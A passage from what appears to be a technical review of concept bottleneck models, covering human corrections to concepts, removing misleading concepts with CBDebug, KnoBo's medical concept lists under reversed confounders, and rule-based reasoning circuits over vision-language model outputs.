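| With L_int | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.2% |
| With L_int and L_mono | – | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.1% |

With L_int, correcting everything helped on average, but in 91.2% of correction orders the loss was at some point higher than with no corrections. The problem is less serious than that percentage suggests, because even a tiny rise in the loss counts, and a rise of 0.0054 may change few answers. The figures are also averages over many images, so a user can't tell from them how likely a correction is to spoil the answer for a particular bird.

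The added loss, L_mono, penalises the model whenever correcting one more concept increases its error. Training corrects a random set of concepts, then one more, and compares the two losses. The penalty can change only the label predictor and the leaked information, not the concept scores, so the model can't reduce it by making its concept predictions worse. L_mono removed most of the harm, measured by its size, though about half of the correction orders still contained a harmful point.

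Bottlenecks with less complete concept lists, which left more of the species information unexplained, had more harmful correction orders and larger harms. The same link appeared in a simulation with five known concepts and up to 15 hidden ones. In that simulation, 84% of all possible orders were harmful when training used neither L_int nor L_mono.

Verghese and colleagues explain partial harm as a distribution shift inside the model. Even when the photograph is ordinary, correcting a concept while leaving the residual unchanged can give the label predictor a combination that was absent from its training data. Complete concept lists don't fully prevent this, because correcting a bird's breast colour but leaving a wrong belly colour can also produce a combination that no real bird has.

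### Updating the leaked information

If the trouble comes from changing a concept while the leaked information stays the same, a model could update both. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, do this by treating the concepts and 20 unnamed residual values as one multivariate Gaussian distribution. For each image, the network predicts an average for every value and a covariance matrix, which describes how the values vary together. When a person corrects the concepts to z_c, the average of the residual values becomes

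μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c)

Here μ_c and μ_r are the original averages of the concepts and residuals, Σ_cc is the covariance among the concepts, and Σ_rc is the covariance between the residuals and the concepts. With one concept of variance 2 and one residual whose covariance with it is 1, a correction that raises the concept by 3 raises the residual by 1.5. If their covariance were 0, the residual would not change.

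Marcou and colleagues report that their model is more accurate than competing designs when the concept list is incomplete, and that corrections still work. They tested it on CUB and AwA2, using the same lists of 22 and 9 concepts as the MixCEM study. The method may help less with leakage poisoning because the network computes both μ_r and the covariances from the image. On a noisy photograph, the update therefore starts from a corrupted value and may also move it by the wrong amount.

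## Removing misleading concepts and retraining

Correcting a concept score changes the answer for only one image. It doesn't help when the scores are right but the label predictor uses water as evidence for a waterbird, because the model will make the same mistake on the next image of a duck on grass. One remedy is to delete the water concept from the model, so that its score no longer affects any answer.

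In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) found that only deleting misleading concepts can make a concept bottleneck model worse. In their method, CBDebug, a person reads the concepts that the model relies on for each class and marks those that should not matter. CBDebug then deletes the marked concepts, uses their scores to reweight and alter the training images, and retrains the model. Unlike CONDA, it needs no images from the new setting.

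### Why deletion can fail

Training fitted the remaining weights and the constant jointly with the deleted concept's weight. In the three-concept bird example, deleting "water behind" leaves the duck with a total of 0.96 − 0.10 − 1.20 = −0.34, so the model would classify it as a landbird even on a lake.

*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* reports this pattern on Waterbirds for a model that gives each concept a learned curve instead of a single weight. For birds in front of water, deleting the background concepts raised accuracy on landbirds from 58% to 98% but lowered it on waterbirds from 89% to 36%, so the edited model called most of these birds landbirds.

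The same paper deleted the concept "cat" from a linear bottleneck whose training pictures of beds mostly contained cats. On test pictures of beds with dogs, accuracy fell from 78% to zero. The paper concludes that the model had relied entirely on the shortcut, but before the deletion the model recognised most of these beds with no cat in the picture. More likely, CLIP also gives pictures of dogs a fairly high "cat" score, and the deletion removed its contribution to the score for "bed".

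Deletion harms some label predictors less than others. *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) proposes one that combines concept scores, and the minimums and maximums of pairs of scores, using positive weights that add up to 1. After a deletion, it rescales the remaining weights so that they still add up to 1, which probably prevents the kind of imbalance that affected the duck. Deletion without retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 46.5% to 68.3% on Waterbirds and from 23.9% to 37.8% on CelebA. Group-DRO, a training method that needs a group label for every training image, reached 67.3% and 47.2%. The results after deletion varied by 10 to 12 points between runs, so the small lead on Waterbirds is weak evidence that deletion works better than Group-DRO there.

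Deleting a concept can also fail because the remaining concept scores still carry its information. For example, "webbed feet" may score higher when the picture contains water. Kim, Wang and Qiu (2024) tested this in *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort*, using only CUB's 112 bird attributes as concepts. They trained a separate classifier to predict the background from the concept scores. It was right 72.8% of the time with scores from a post-hoc CBM and 53.0% with scores from a bottleneck trained on human labels, compared with 50% for guessing.

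Kim and colleagues suggest two causes. CLIP may have learned from pictures in which webbed feet usually appear near water, and its soft scores can carry more extra information than the yes-or-no concepts of the human-labelled model. Alshami and colleagues found that soft scores leak more information about the label than hard ones. Since the two bottlenecks differ in both respects, the experiment can't show which cause matters more.

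Ordinary retraining can bring the deleted information back into use. Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, trained a CLIP-based bottleneck to recognise actions such as frying. They measured bias as how much its predictions revealed about a person's gender, beyond what chance errors at the same accuracy would reveal. Deleting the 46 concepts that a language model rated as most gender-related and then retraining did not reduce this bias. Setting the same concepts to zero in the original model, without retraining, reduced it only from 8.2% to about 7.9%.

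### From marked concepts to weighted images

Marking "beach" as a misleading concept doesn't show which images contain a beach. CBDebug estimates that from the bottleneck, recording the scores of all the marked concepts for each training image i as a list vᵢ.

The next step, permutation weighting, pairs each list vᵢ with the image's label yᵢ. It then makes a copy of the data in which the labels are shuffled among the images, which breaks any link between background and bird. A classifier learns to tell real pairs from shuffled ones. If η(y, v) is its estimated probability that a pair comes from the shuffled copy, the image's weight is

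uᵢ = η(yᵢ, vᵢ) / (1 − η(yᵢ, vᵢ))

A pair with η = 0.8 gets a weight of 4, and one with η = 0.2 gets 0.25. If the classifier were perfect, the weight would equal p(y)p(v) / p(y, v). This is how often the pair would occur if label and background were independent, divided by how often it actually occurs.

The usual version of Waterbirds has 4,795 training photographs, of which 1,113 show waterbirds and 3,554 have land backgrounds. If bird type and background were unrelated, about 1,113 × 3,554 / 4,795 = 825 photographs would show a waterbird on land. Only 56 do, so the ideal weight for each is 825 / 56 = 14.7. The table compares the ideal weights with the average weights that CBDebug assigned after one user's feedback.

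| Bird and background | Photographs | Ideal weight | Weighted total, ideal | CBDebug's average weight | Weighted total, CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.78 | 2,729 | 1.1 | 3,848 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 5.18 | 953 | 2.9 | 534 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 14.73 | 825 | 7.1 | 398 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.27 | 288 | 0.6 | 634 |

Before weighting, 95% of landbirds and 5% of waterbirds are on land. With the ideal weights, both shares would be 74%, and the background would be uncorrelated with the type of bird. With CBDebug's weights, the shares are about 88% and 39%. The correlation is much weaker but remains, probably because the marked concepts' scores don't perfectly predict the background.

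Reweighting also makes training depend heavily on 56 photographs. If there were none, as in the version that Choi and colleagues used, no weights could balance the groups. CBDebug therefore also alters some of the common images, choosing image i with probability

[(u_max − uᵢ) / (u_max − u_min)]^γ

where γ is usually 2. If the four averages in the table were the only weights, CBDebug would alter every waterbird on water, 85% of landbirds on land, 42% of landbirds on water and no waterbirds on land.

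To alter an image for a post-hoc CBM, CBDebug picks one of the marked concepts at random, such as "bamboo", and blends in a generated picture of it. The result is 75% original image and 25% bamboo, and the label stays the same. This creates more images of waterbirds with signs of land. But because the choice is random, CBDebug may also blend more water into an image of a waterbird on a lake.

Finally, CBDebug retrains the model on the weighted and altered images. In a post-hoc CBM, this changes only the label predictor. If the "webbed feet" score rose when the background was water, it will still do so after retraining, but that rise is less useful for predicting the label in the reweighted data.

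### Results with people and a language model

Enouen and Galhotra tested CBDebug on a post-hoc CBM and on PIP-Net, an image network that isn't built on a VLM. PIP-Net's concepts are unnamed visual patterns, so users judge each one from the ten training patches that activate it most. CBDebug retrains all of PIP-Net and alters images by pasting in patches that show the marked concepts.

Six computer science graduate students marked concepts for both models on two datasets, Waterbirds and a version of MetaShift. In this version of MetaShift, the task is to tell cats from dogs, and the misleading feature is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. The table shows average worst-group accuracy.

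| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Deletion only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Reweighting only | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| Altered images only | 75.5% | 55.6% | 25.9% | 86.3% |
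| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Deletion alone helped PIP-Net slightly but lowered the post-hoc CBM's accuracy by more than ten points on both datasets. Enouen and Galhotra suggest this is because PIP-Net uses 100 to 200 concepts and the post-hoc CBM only 10 to 30, so each deletion removes a larger part of what the post-hoc CBM relies on.

The largest gain, from 25.8% to 51.9%, is the improvement of "up to 26%" reported in the paper's introduction. That figure is in percentage points, and the gain brings the model only to about the level of guessing between two classes. Results varied widely between sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points. Reweighting alone did slightly better than the full method in this column, but the full method did best in the other three.

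The original post-hoc CBM gave large weights to "beach", "harbor" and "lake" as evidence for waterbirds. After deletion and ordinary retraining, it used "sea" and "water" instead. These background concepts were still on the list because users had seen only the concepts that the model was using. After CBDebug, the five concepts with the largest weights were all bird features, such as "duck-like body" and "orange eyes". These names are encouraging, but Kim and colleagues' experiment shows that CLIP's scores for bird features can also carry information about the background.

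Enouen and Galhotra then replaced the students with GPT-3.5-turbo, which judged each concept from its name. This let them add two datasets for the post-hoc CBM. The CelebA task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, with gender as the misleading feature. The ISIC task is to tell benign from malignant skin lesions in photographs that may also contain rulers, ink marks or gel bubbles. The table gives worst-group accuracy for every dataset except ISIC, for which it gives the area under the ROC curve (guessing scores 50).

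| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | CelebA | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8% | 84.5% | 8.7% | 39.3 |
| Deletion only | 2.5% | 79.6% | 6.5% | 41.7 |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 38.0% | 83.0% | 22.2% | 37.7 |
| Reweighting only | 61.9% | 84.1% | 53.3% | 52.6 |
| Altered images only | 32.9% | 84.4% | 38.9% | 18.6 |
| CBDebug | 58.3% | 87.5% | 51.3% | 58.0 |

The language model's feedback worked about as well as the students' on the two datasets where both were tested. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by 42.6 points, though average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. The ISIC result is still close to chance, with a standard deviation of 11.6. Altering images without reweighting hurt performance badly on ISIC, perhaps because the generated images look nothing like skin.

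Other methods try to find misleading features without feedback. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a model, then trains a second with more weight on the images the first got wrong. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one and gives more weight to images that the biased model does poorly on. With PIP-Net on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 71.7% for JTT, 75.4% for LfF and 79.4% for CBDebug. On MetaShift, the figures were 51.9%, 56.0% and 57.3%. CBDebug's lead over LfF on MetaShift is smaller than the variation between CBDebug sessions. Enouen and Galhotra did not run this comparison on the post-hoc CBM, where CBDebug's gains were largest.

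### What the feedback has to cover

CBDebug can balance the data only against features that someone has marked, so the misleading feature must be among the concepts. Enouen and Galhotra therefore included scenery and household objects in the concept lists for Waterbirds, MetaShift and CelebA. The ISIC list contained clinical signs and general textures but no concept for a ruler or an ink mark. Textures such as "lined" or "stained" could at best stand in for them, which may partly explain the weak result.

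The person must also recognise the feature as misleading. The students were told about shortcuts and asked to look for irrelevant concepts, so this was easier for them than it would be for an unsuspecting user. Even so, two students reviewing the same post-hoc CBM agreed only 51.4% of the time on Waterbirds and 44.8% on MetaShift. Agreement was much higher for PIP-Net's image patches, at 97.9% and 82.4%.

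Mistaken feedback can do harm, because the reweighting weakens the link between the label and whatever concept the user marked. If a user marked "webbed feet", training would treat a real difference between the birds as a spurious correlation. Each mark also applies to every class, so a user can't keep a concept for one class and remove it for another.

One round of feedback may not be enough. On CelebA, CBDebug removed "male face" from the top concepts for dark hair, but the new top five included "granite", "mirror" and "house".

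Kim and colleagues tried to find misleading concepts automatically. They had LLaVA describe every training image and GPT-3 extract keywords from the descriptions. They then dropped any concept that resembled a keyword whose correlation with the class was above 0.3. On the Waterbirds dataset, this caught words such as "tree". But real features such as webbed feet also correlate with waterbirds, so correlation can't be used to tell them from misleading ones.

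They also replaced CLIP's soft scores with LLaVA's yes-or-no answers about the 112 bird attributes. A bottleneck trained on these answers reached 80.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 85.0% for one trained on human labels. The 80.8% is far above the 51.9% that the post-hoc CBM reached after CBDebug, though the models differ in other ways. Only 21% of LLaVA's "yes" answers matched the human labels, so the bottleneck's accuracy doesn't show that LLaVA recognised the attributes well.

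## Medical concepts taken from textbooks

Removing a misleading concept from a trained model requires someone to notice it first. A designer can instead try to keep such concepts out by choosing the list in advance from established knowledge. *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct claim that this produces a robust classifier. Its system, KnoBo (Knowledge-enhanced Bottlenecks), uses concepts from medical documents to classify chest X-rays and pictures of skin lesions. Yue Yang, the paper's first author, also led the earlier work on LaBo.

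### When the hospital predicts the diagnosis

A confounder is a feature, such as a patient's age, that is correlated with the diagnosis in the training data but that the model should not use to make the diagnosis. Yang and colleagues built ten two-class datasets in which the confounder and the diagnosis are perfectly correlated. In one, the training images of atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung) come from one public X-ray collection, and those of effusion (fluid around the lung) come from another. The test images reverse the pairing. A model that learned only to recognise the collection would score 100% on images like its training data and 0% on the test images. A fine-tuned vision transformer, a standard image network, scored 99.9% and 0.1%.

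Yang and colleagues attribute such failures to image networks' lack of built-in assumptions suited to medicine. To test this, they passed images through networks with random weights and trained a linear classifier on the output. On everyday photographs, features from an untrained transformer averaged 30.7% accuracy, compared with 16.0% for raw pixel values. On X-rays, raw pixels did better, with 53.2% accuracy compared with 50.6% for the transformer's features. On skin lesions, the two were about equal.

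This is weak evidence about the cause. The networks that failed on the confounded datasets had already learned from large sets of medical images. A cue that predicts the training label perfectly would also mislead most models, whatever their built-in assumptions.

### From articles to a diagnosis

KnoBo's concept list starts from disease names. A search program retrieves ten passages about each disease, and GPT-4 summarises them as yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" (a hazy area in the lung). The questions must be answerable from the image alone and must not contain the disease's name. Each new question becomes a search query, and the process repeats until there are about 200 concepts. Yang and colleagues keep the 150 that their detectors recognise most accurately. They use one list for all X-ray datasets and another for all skin datasets, whereas LaBo generates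 a new list for each dataset.

Each concept gets its own detector, trained on images with accompanying text. For X-rays, these come from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,110 images with radiologists' reports. A language model, Flan-T5, reads 2,000 reports per concept and judges whether each one implies the concept. Half are the reports most similar to the concept, and half are random. The detector is a logistic regression on image features φ(x) from a version of CLIP fine-tuned on medical data:

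g_c(x) = σ(w_c · φ(x))

Here w_c holds the detector's weights, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

Yang and colleagues had no such reports for skin lesions, so they used GPT-4V, a generative VLM, to describe 56,590 images. A VLM's description may not depend on what the image shows. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) reports this problem.

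The label predictor is a linear layer on top of the 150 probabilities. For each class and concept, a language model chooses a preferred sign: +1 if the concept should count in favour of the class and −1 if it should count against it. Training then adds a penalty to the usual loss:

L_prior = average of |tanh(w) − w_prior| over all pairs of class and concept

If the preferred sign w_prior is +1, the penalty is 0.24 for a weight w of 1, 1 for a weight of 0 and 1.76 for a weight of −1. A weight can still take the opposite sign if the data support it strongly enough. Because no concept can be marked "irrelevant", the penalty pushes every weight away from zero, whereas the sparsity penalties described earlier push weights toward zero. An answer can therefore depend on all 150 concepts, which makes it harder to check than one based on five.

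### Accuracy with the confounder reversed

The table gives percentage accuracy on images like the training data, then on images with the pairing reversed. Guessing scores 50%. Language-shaped learning (LSL) fine-tunes CLIP on the concept labels used to train KnoBo's detectors, then trains a linear probe on the new features, with no bottleneck.

| Images and confounder | Fine-tuned transformer | Linear probe | LSL | KnoBo |
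|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, sex | 97.0 → 30.9 | 94.2 → 46.7 | 84.0 → 74.3 | 88.6 → 78.6 |
| X-ray, age | 97.4 → 3.2 | 95.0 → 11.4 | 79.8 → 53.8 | 88.8 → 38.8 |
| X-ray, standing or lying | 99.7 → 2.7 | 99.3 → 17.0 | 95.3 → 39.0 | 95.7 → 45.3 |
| X-ray, race | 89.4 → 48.2 | 87.8 → 71.4 | 80.4 → 76.4 | 84.0 → 79.0 |
| X-ray, source collection | 99.9 → 0.1 | 99.6 → 6.8 | 95.0 → 31.8 | 91.6 → 52.3 |
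| Skin, sex | 92.0 → 69.0 | 86.0 → 69.7 | 82.7 → 78.3 | 84.0 → 79.7 |
| Skin, age | 95.0 → 61.3 | 92.7 → 60.7 | 90.3 → 66.0 | 88.0 → 67.7 |
| Skin, body site | 94.8 → 38.3 | 90.2 → 37.2 | 84.3 → 50.2 | 80.7 → 58.8 |
| Skin, skin colour | 96.9 → 59.2 | 90.8 → 65.8 | 87.3 → 73.1 | 89.2 → 75.8 |
| Skin, hospital | 99.2 → 10.0 | 100.0 → 27.1 | 99.6 → 27.9 | 88.2 → 77.5 |

KnoBo had the highest accuracy on the reversed images in eight of the ten datasets. It still did worse than guessing when the confounder was age or position in X-rays, and barely better than guessing when the confounder was the source collection.

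The next table averages these results, gives the mean of the two accuracies in brackets, and adds ten ordinary datasets split at random. The hybrid post-hoc CBM uses KnoBo's concept list but scores the concepts with CLIP and adds a bypass.

| Model | X-ray, confounded | X-ray, ordinary | Skin, confounded | Skin, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned transformer | 96.7 → 17.0 (56.8) | 70.2 | 95.6 → 47.6 (71.6) | 84.3 |
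| Fine-tuned DenseNet | 93.2 → 20.9 (57.1) | 66.0 | 90.6 → 50.3 (70.4) | 71.0 |
| Linear probe | 95.2 → 30.7 (62.9) | 73.8 | 91.9 → 52.1 (72.0) | 82.8 |
| LSL | 86.9 → 55.1 (71.0) | 67.0 | 88.9 → 59.1 (74.0) | 77.2 |
| Hybrid post-hoc CBM | 95.2 → 30.6 (62.9) | 74.7 | 92.2 → 52.0 (72.1) | 81.7 |
| LaBo | 93.5 → 34.8 (64.2) | 72.1 | 89.9 → 51.4 (70.6) | 80.0 |
| KnoBo | 89.7 → 58.8 (74.3) | 73.1 | 86.0 → 70.5 (78.3) | 78.1 |

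The paper's headline gain of 32.4 points is KnoBo's average lead over the fine-tuned transformer on the reversed images. KnoBo's lead over LSL, a much stronger baseline, is 3.7 points on X-rays and 11.4 on skin lesions, and the skin-lesion lead falls to 3.6 points without the hospital dataset. On X-rays, LSL alone achieves 24 of the 28 points that KnoBo gains over the linear probe, so training on concept labels seems to account for most of the robustness there, with or without a bottleneck. KnoBo is also six points more accurate than LSL on ordinary X-rays.

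On ordinary X-rays, KnoBo averages only 0.7 points below the linear probe, but the gap is much larger on COVID-QU, a set of COVID-19 and pneumonia images, where KnoBo scored 88.0% and the probe 94.9%. On ordinary skin lesions, KnoBo is 4.7 points behind the probe and 6.2 behind the fine-tuned transformer. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the machine-written descriptions. A hospital whose new patients resemble its old ones would lose accuracy on skin lesions by switching from either model to KnoBo.

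The hybrid post-hoc CBM was no more robust than the linear probe, even though it used KnoBo's concept list. Its bypass could learn the confounder directly from the image features.

### Do the documents matter?

Yang and colleagues built four concept lists, each from a different source of documents, and a fifth by asking GPT-4 for concepts without giving it any documents. The sources included 5.5 million articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and StatPearls, a medical reference work. The "confounded" columns average the accuracies before and after the reversal.

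| Source of concepts | X-ray, confounded | X-ray, ordinary | Skin, confounded | Skin, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without documents | 72.9 | 72.8 | 78.4 | 77.0 |
| Textbooks | 72.0 | 72.9 | 77.5 | 78.3 |
| Wikipedia | 72.8 | 72.7 | 77.6 | 77.9 |
| StatPearls | 73.4 | 72.0 | 77.1 | 79.1 |
| PubMed | 74.3 | 73.1 | 78.3 | 78.1 |

Concepts drawn from PubMed did best overall, but they beat those GPT-4 produced without documents by less than a point on average across the two kinds of dataset. Using GPT-4 instead of Flan-T5 to read the reports changed the X-ray average by almost as much. On the confounded datasets, concepts from textbooks did slightly worse than those produced without documents. GPT-4 probably learned much of this medicine during training.

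Two medical students rated 30 concepts from each list on a scale from 1 to 4. For X-rays, they rated GPT-4's unaided concepts as more relevant than those from PubMed (3.83 against 3.70) and easier to check in an image (3.03 against 2.77). Some concepts taken from documents can't be checked in a single image. For example, "Can worsening consolidation be observed?" requires an earlier X-ray. The clearest benefit of using documents is that a doctor can trace each concept to its source passage.

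### What makes KnoBo robust

*A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* also reports what happens when one part of the system is missing.

| Version | X-ray, confounded | X-ray, ordinary | Skin, confounded | Skin, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full KnoBo | 89.7 → 58.8 | 73.1 | 86.0 → 70.5 | 78.1 |
| CLIP similarities replace the detectors | 87.8 → 51.5 | 70.1 | 83.7 → 69.4 | 70.2 |
| No preferred signs | 91.6 → 48.1 | 73.6 | 86.5 → 69.1 | 78.4 |

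On X-rays, the preferred signs add 10.7 points on the reversed images, and without them KnoBo does worse than LSL. On skin lesions, they add only 1.4 points. The trained detectors help on both kinds of image, but on skin lesions they mainly raise accuracy on ordinary data.

The order of training probably explains much of the rest. The detectors are trained on images in which the diagnosis has not been tied to a confounder, and are then frozen. Only the label predictor is trained on the confounded images, and it has 150 inputs per class, compared with 768 for a linear probe. A layer with so few concepts also can't reproduce an arbitrary linear probe, while a layer with a longer list can.

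Some concepts are close to the diagnosis itself. One question on the PubMed list is "Is there lung collapse?", which GPT-4 wrote from a passage about atelectasis, the medical term for lung collapse. The question therefore follows the rule against disease names only in its wording. Three of the five confounded X-ray datasets ask the model to tell atelectasis from effusion. On these, KnoBo has a detector for one of the two answers, trained on outside data without the confounder. It would be useful to compare KnoBo with a classifier trained to recognise the two diseases directly from the MIMIC-CXR reports. If that classifier were equally robust, KnoBo's robustness on these datasets would be due to the outside labels rather than the list of concepts.

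The lists also sometimes include the confounder. In the body-site dataset, the confounder is whether a lesion is on the head or an extremity. The skin concepts that the students marked as irrelevant included "Is the lesion located on the surface of extremities?" and "Are skin lesions involving the face and scalp?"

### Do the detectors leak the confounder?

A detector for "enlarged heart" can still respond to age even if "old patient" isn't on the list of concepts. Yang and colleagues don't report testing this, but their accuracy figures provide indirect evidence. If the concept scores were unrelated to age among patients with the same diagnosis, reversing the pairing of age and diagnosis would leave the scores for each diagnosis unchanged, and accuracy would stay about the same. It fell from 88.8% to 38.8%, so the scores must carry a lot of information about age. Accuracy on skin images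 fell only from 88.2% to 77.5% when the pairing with hospital was reversed, so by the same reasoning the skin concept scores carry less information about the hospital.

Some of this information may be legitimate, since older patients more often have enlarged hearts. To measure how much of it is leakage, researchers could compare a classifier that predicts age from KnoBo's scores with one that predicts it from radiologists' findings. They could base this on the Waterbirds test described earlier, which predicted the background from a bird's concept scores.

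Later work on other medical image encoders makes leakage plausible. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, studied features from three encoders on the same two X-ray collections that KnoBo's confounded datasets come from. When they erased the information about sex, race and age that a linear classifier can recover, the age groups differed less in how often a diagnostic model classified sick patients as healthy, so some of that information had affected the diagnoses. KnoBo's detectors are also linear functions of such features, apart from the final σ, so they could use it too.

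Age information is difficult to erase completely. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) found that a small non-linear network could still predict age after linear classifiers had dropped to chance. It also found that disease scores rose with age among patients whose X-rays showed no disease, with rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.27.

### Medical systems since KnoBo

No independent rerun of KnoBo's confounded tests appears to have come out by December 2026. The closest later work supports one of its parts, the use of medical knowledge to limit how concepts count towards a diagnosis. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, had a radiologist rate the link between each of 11 findings and six diagnostic labels as strong, weak or absent. Their model, XpertCausal, treats diseases as causes of findings. The probability that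 finding k is present is

1 − (1 − λ_k) · Π (1 − η_jk)

where the product runs over the diseases j that the patient has. The number η_jk is the chance that disease j produces the finding, and λ_k is the chance that it appears for some other reason. If λ is 0.05 and pneumonia has an η of 0.6 for opacities, a patient with pneumonia shows them with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.62. If the patient also has heart failure, with an η of 0.3, the probability rises to 0.73. XpertCausal then uses Bayes' theorem to work backwards from the predicted findings to the diseases. Training adjusts the strengths, but a link that the radiologist marked as absent stays at zero, which is stricter than KnoBo's penalty.

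On MIMIC-CXR, XpertCausal had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.797. The same model with links learned freely from data reached 0.763, a decision tree on the same concept scores 0.736, and a standard network 0.683. The comparison with learned links is good evidence that the radiologist's knowledge helped, because the two models differ in little else. The gap to the standard network is harder to interpret because Rafferty and colleagues extracted both the findings and the diagnoses from the same reports, so the two are closely linked by construction. They also trained and tested on a single collection, so they did not test whether the constraint helps at a new hospital.

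Other recent systems address the loss of accuracy caused by adding a concept layer. *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) adds concepts from medical literature to a list that experts have already labelled. In the 2024 version of the paper, this model correctly classified 88.2% of skin lesions in the Derm7pt dataset, compared with 86.5% for a standard network, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. *DDxBasis* (2026) reports a concept-based explanation that leaves its classifier's accuracy unchanged on five medical tasks. Neither result measures accuracy when a confounder is reversed.

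Yang and colleagues expected better medical models to make concept detectors easier to train. SmartX Lab's *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision–Language Pre-training* (2026) describes one candidate, ConceptCLIP, a biomedical model trained on images, text and medical concepts. If its concept scores also reflect a patient's age or hospital, a doctor could try to correct them by hand. But *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) notes that such corrections often require specialist knowledge and don't consistently improve accuracy on out-of-distribution medical images.

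## Recognising objects with a model and applying rules with a circuit

KnoBo's training only encourages its label predictor to agree with medical knowledge. When people know the whole rule for deriving the answer from concepts, they can supply it, and the second stage needs no training. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (Chen, Vergari and Zhao, 2026) tests such a system, VLC. A generative VLM names the objects in a picture, and a logic circuit computes the answer from those names. The test pictures contain more objects than the training pictures, or objects that look different, but the rule stays the same.

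A supplied rule can also compute functions that a linear label predictor cannot, such as XOR, which is 1 if two binary digits differ and 0 if they match. A linear predictor would need its weighted sums for (0,1) and (1,0) to lie above a threshold and those for (0,0) and (1,1) to lie below it. This is impossible because the first two sums always have the same total as the last two.

### Turning a rule into a circuit

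Chen and colleagues used three tasks. In the addition task, the picture shows two rows of handwritten digits, and the answer is the sum of the two numbers they form. In the XOR task, the picture shows a row of handwritten zeros and ones, and the answer is 1 if the number of ones is odd. In the third task, the picture shows coloured circles, squares and triangles, and the answer is "true" if all shapes of the same kind have the same colour. For example, a picture with a red circle and a blue circle is "false".

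A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates with yes-or-no inputs. A program called pySDD compiles each rule, which means that it turns the rule's formula into a circuit with the same output for every input. For addition, the rule is column addition in binary. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the binary digits of the two numbers in column i, counted from the right, and let cᵢ be the carry into that column. Writing ⊕ for XOR, the digit of the sum and the next carry are

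sᵢ = aᵢ ⊕ bᵢ ⊕ cᵢ

cᵢ₊₁ = (aᵢ AND bᵢ) OR ((aᵢ ⊕ bᵢ) AND cᵢ)

Suppose the VLM reads the two rows as "640, 280". Ordinary code converts these numbers to binary, giving 1010000000 and 0100011000, and the circuit outputs 1110011000, which is 920. Nothing carries in this sum because 640 and 280 never have a 1 in the same column. Adding 3 and 1, or 11 and 01 in binary, does require carrying. The right-hand column gives 0 and carries 1, the next column does the same, and the result is 100, or 4.

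Ordinary code first compares every pair of shapes. The circuit then checks that, in each pair, either the kinds differ or the colours match. The number of pairs grows from three with three shapes to 21 with seven.

Ordinary code can also apply the rules. When Chen and colleagues replaced the XOR circuit with a few lines of Python, accuracy barely changed. Both the circuit and the code receive only definite values, such as "1" or "red", and neither changes during training, so neither can learn to exploit small differences between soft scores the way the label predictors of many bottlenecks do.

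### Prism and ViperGPT

Two earlier systems also separate seeing from reasoning. *Prism* (Qiao, Duan and colleagues, 2024) has a VLM describe an image and a language model answer the question from the description alone. The language model can first read the question and tell the VLM what to look for. With GPT-4o in both roles, the system scored 61% on MMStar, a benchmark of visual questions, only slightly below the 61.6% GPT-4o scored when it answered directly. Most of the smaller VLMs did better when GPT-3.5 did the reasoning. A person can read the description but can't see how the language model gets from it to the answer.

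*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) makes those steps visible by having a language model turn each question into a Python program that calls vision models. One question was how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair. The program uses a detector to find the muffins and the children, counts eight muffins and two children, and divides to get four.

Surís and colleagues say this design guarantees faithfulness by construction. The guarantee covers the arithmetic, which Python does exactly, but not the counts, which are wrong if the detector misses a muffin. On GQA, a benchmark of multi-step questions, ViperGPT scored 48.1%. BLIP-2, one of the VLMs it calls, scored 44.7% alone, and the best model trained on the benchmark scored 72.1%.

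### More objects, same rule

Chen and colleagues compared VLC with both systems, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the VLM throughout. They also tested the VLM alone, either prompted with the rule and five worked examples or fine-tuned on 10,000 pictures with their answers. The training pictures had three objects, or two three-digit numbers in the addition task. The table shows percentage accuracy with three, five and seven objects, or with that many digits per number in the addition task.

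| Method | Addition | XOR | Shapes and colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 27.0 → 7.0 → 1.9 | 71.7 → 49.5 → 50.1 | 65.1 → 62.1 → 66.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 79.7 → 2.5 → 1.4 | 99.8 → 46.6 → 52.0 | 100.0 → 64.3 → 57.8 |
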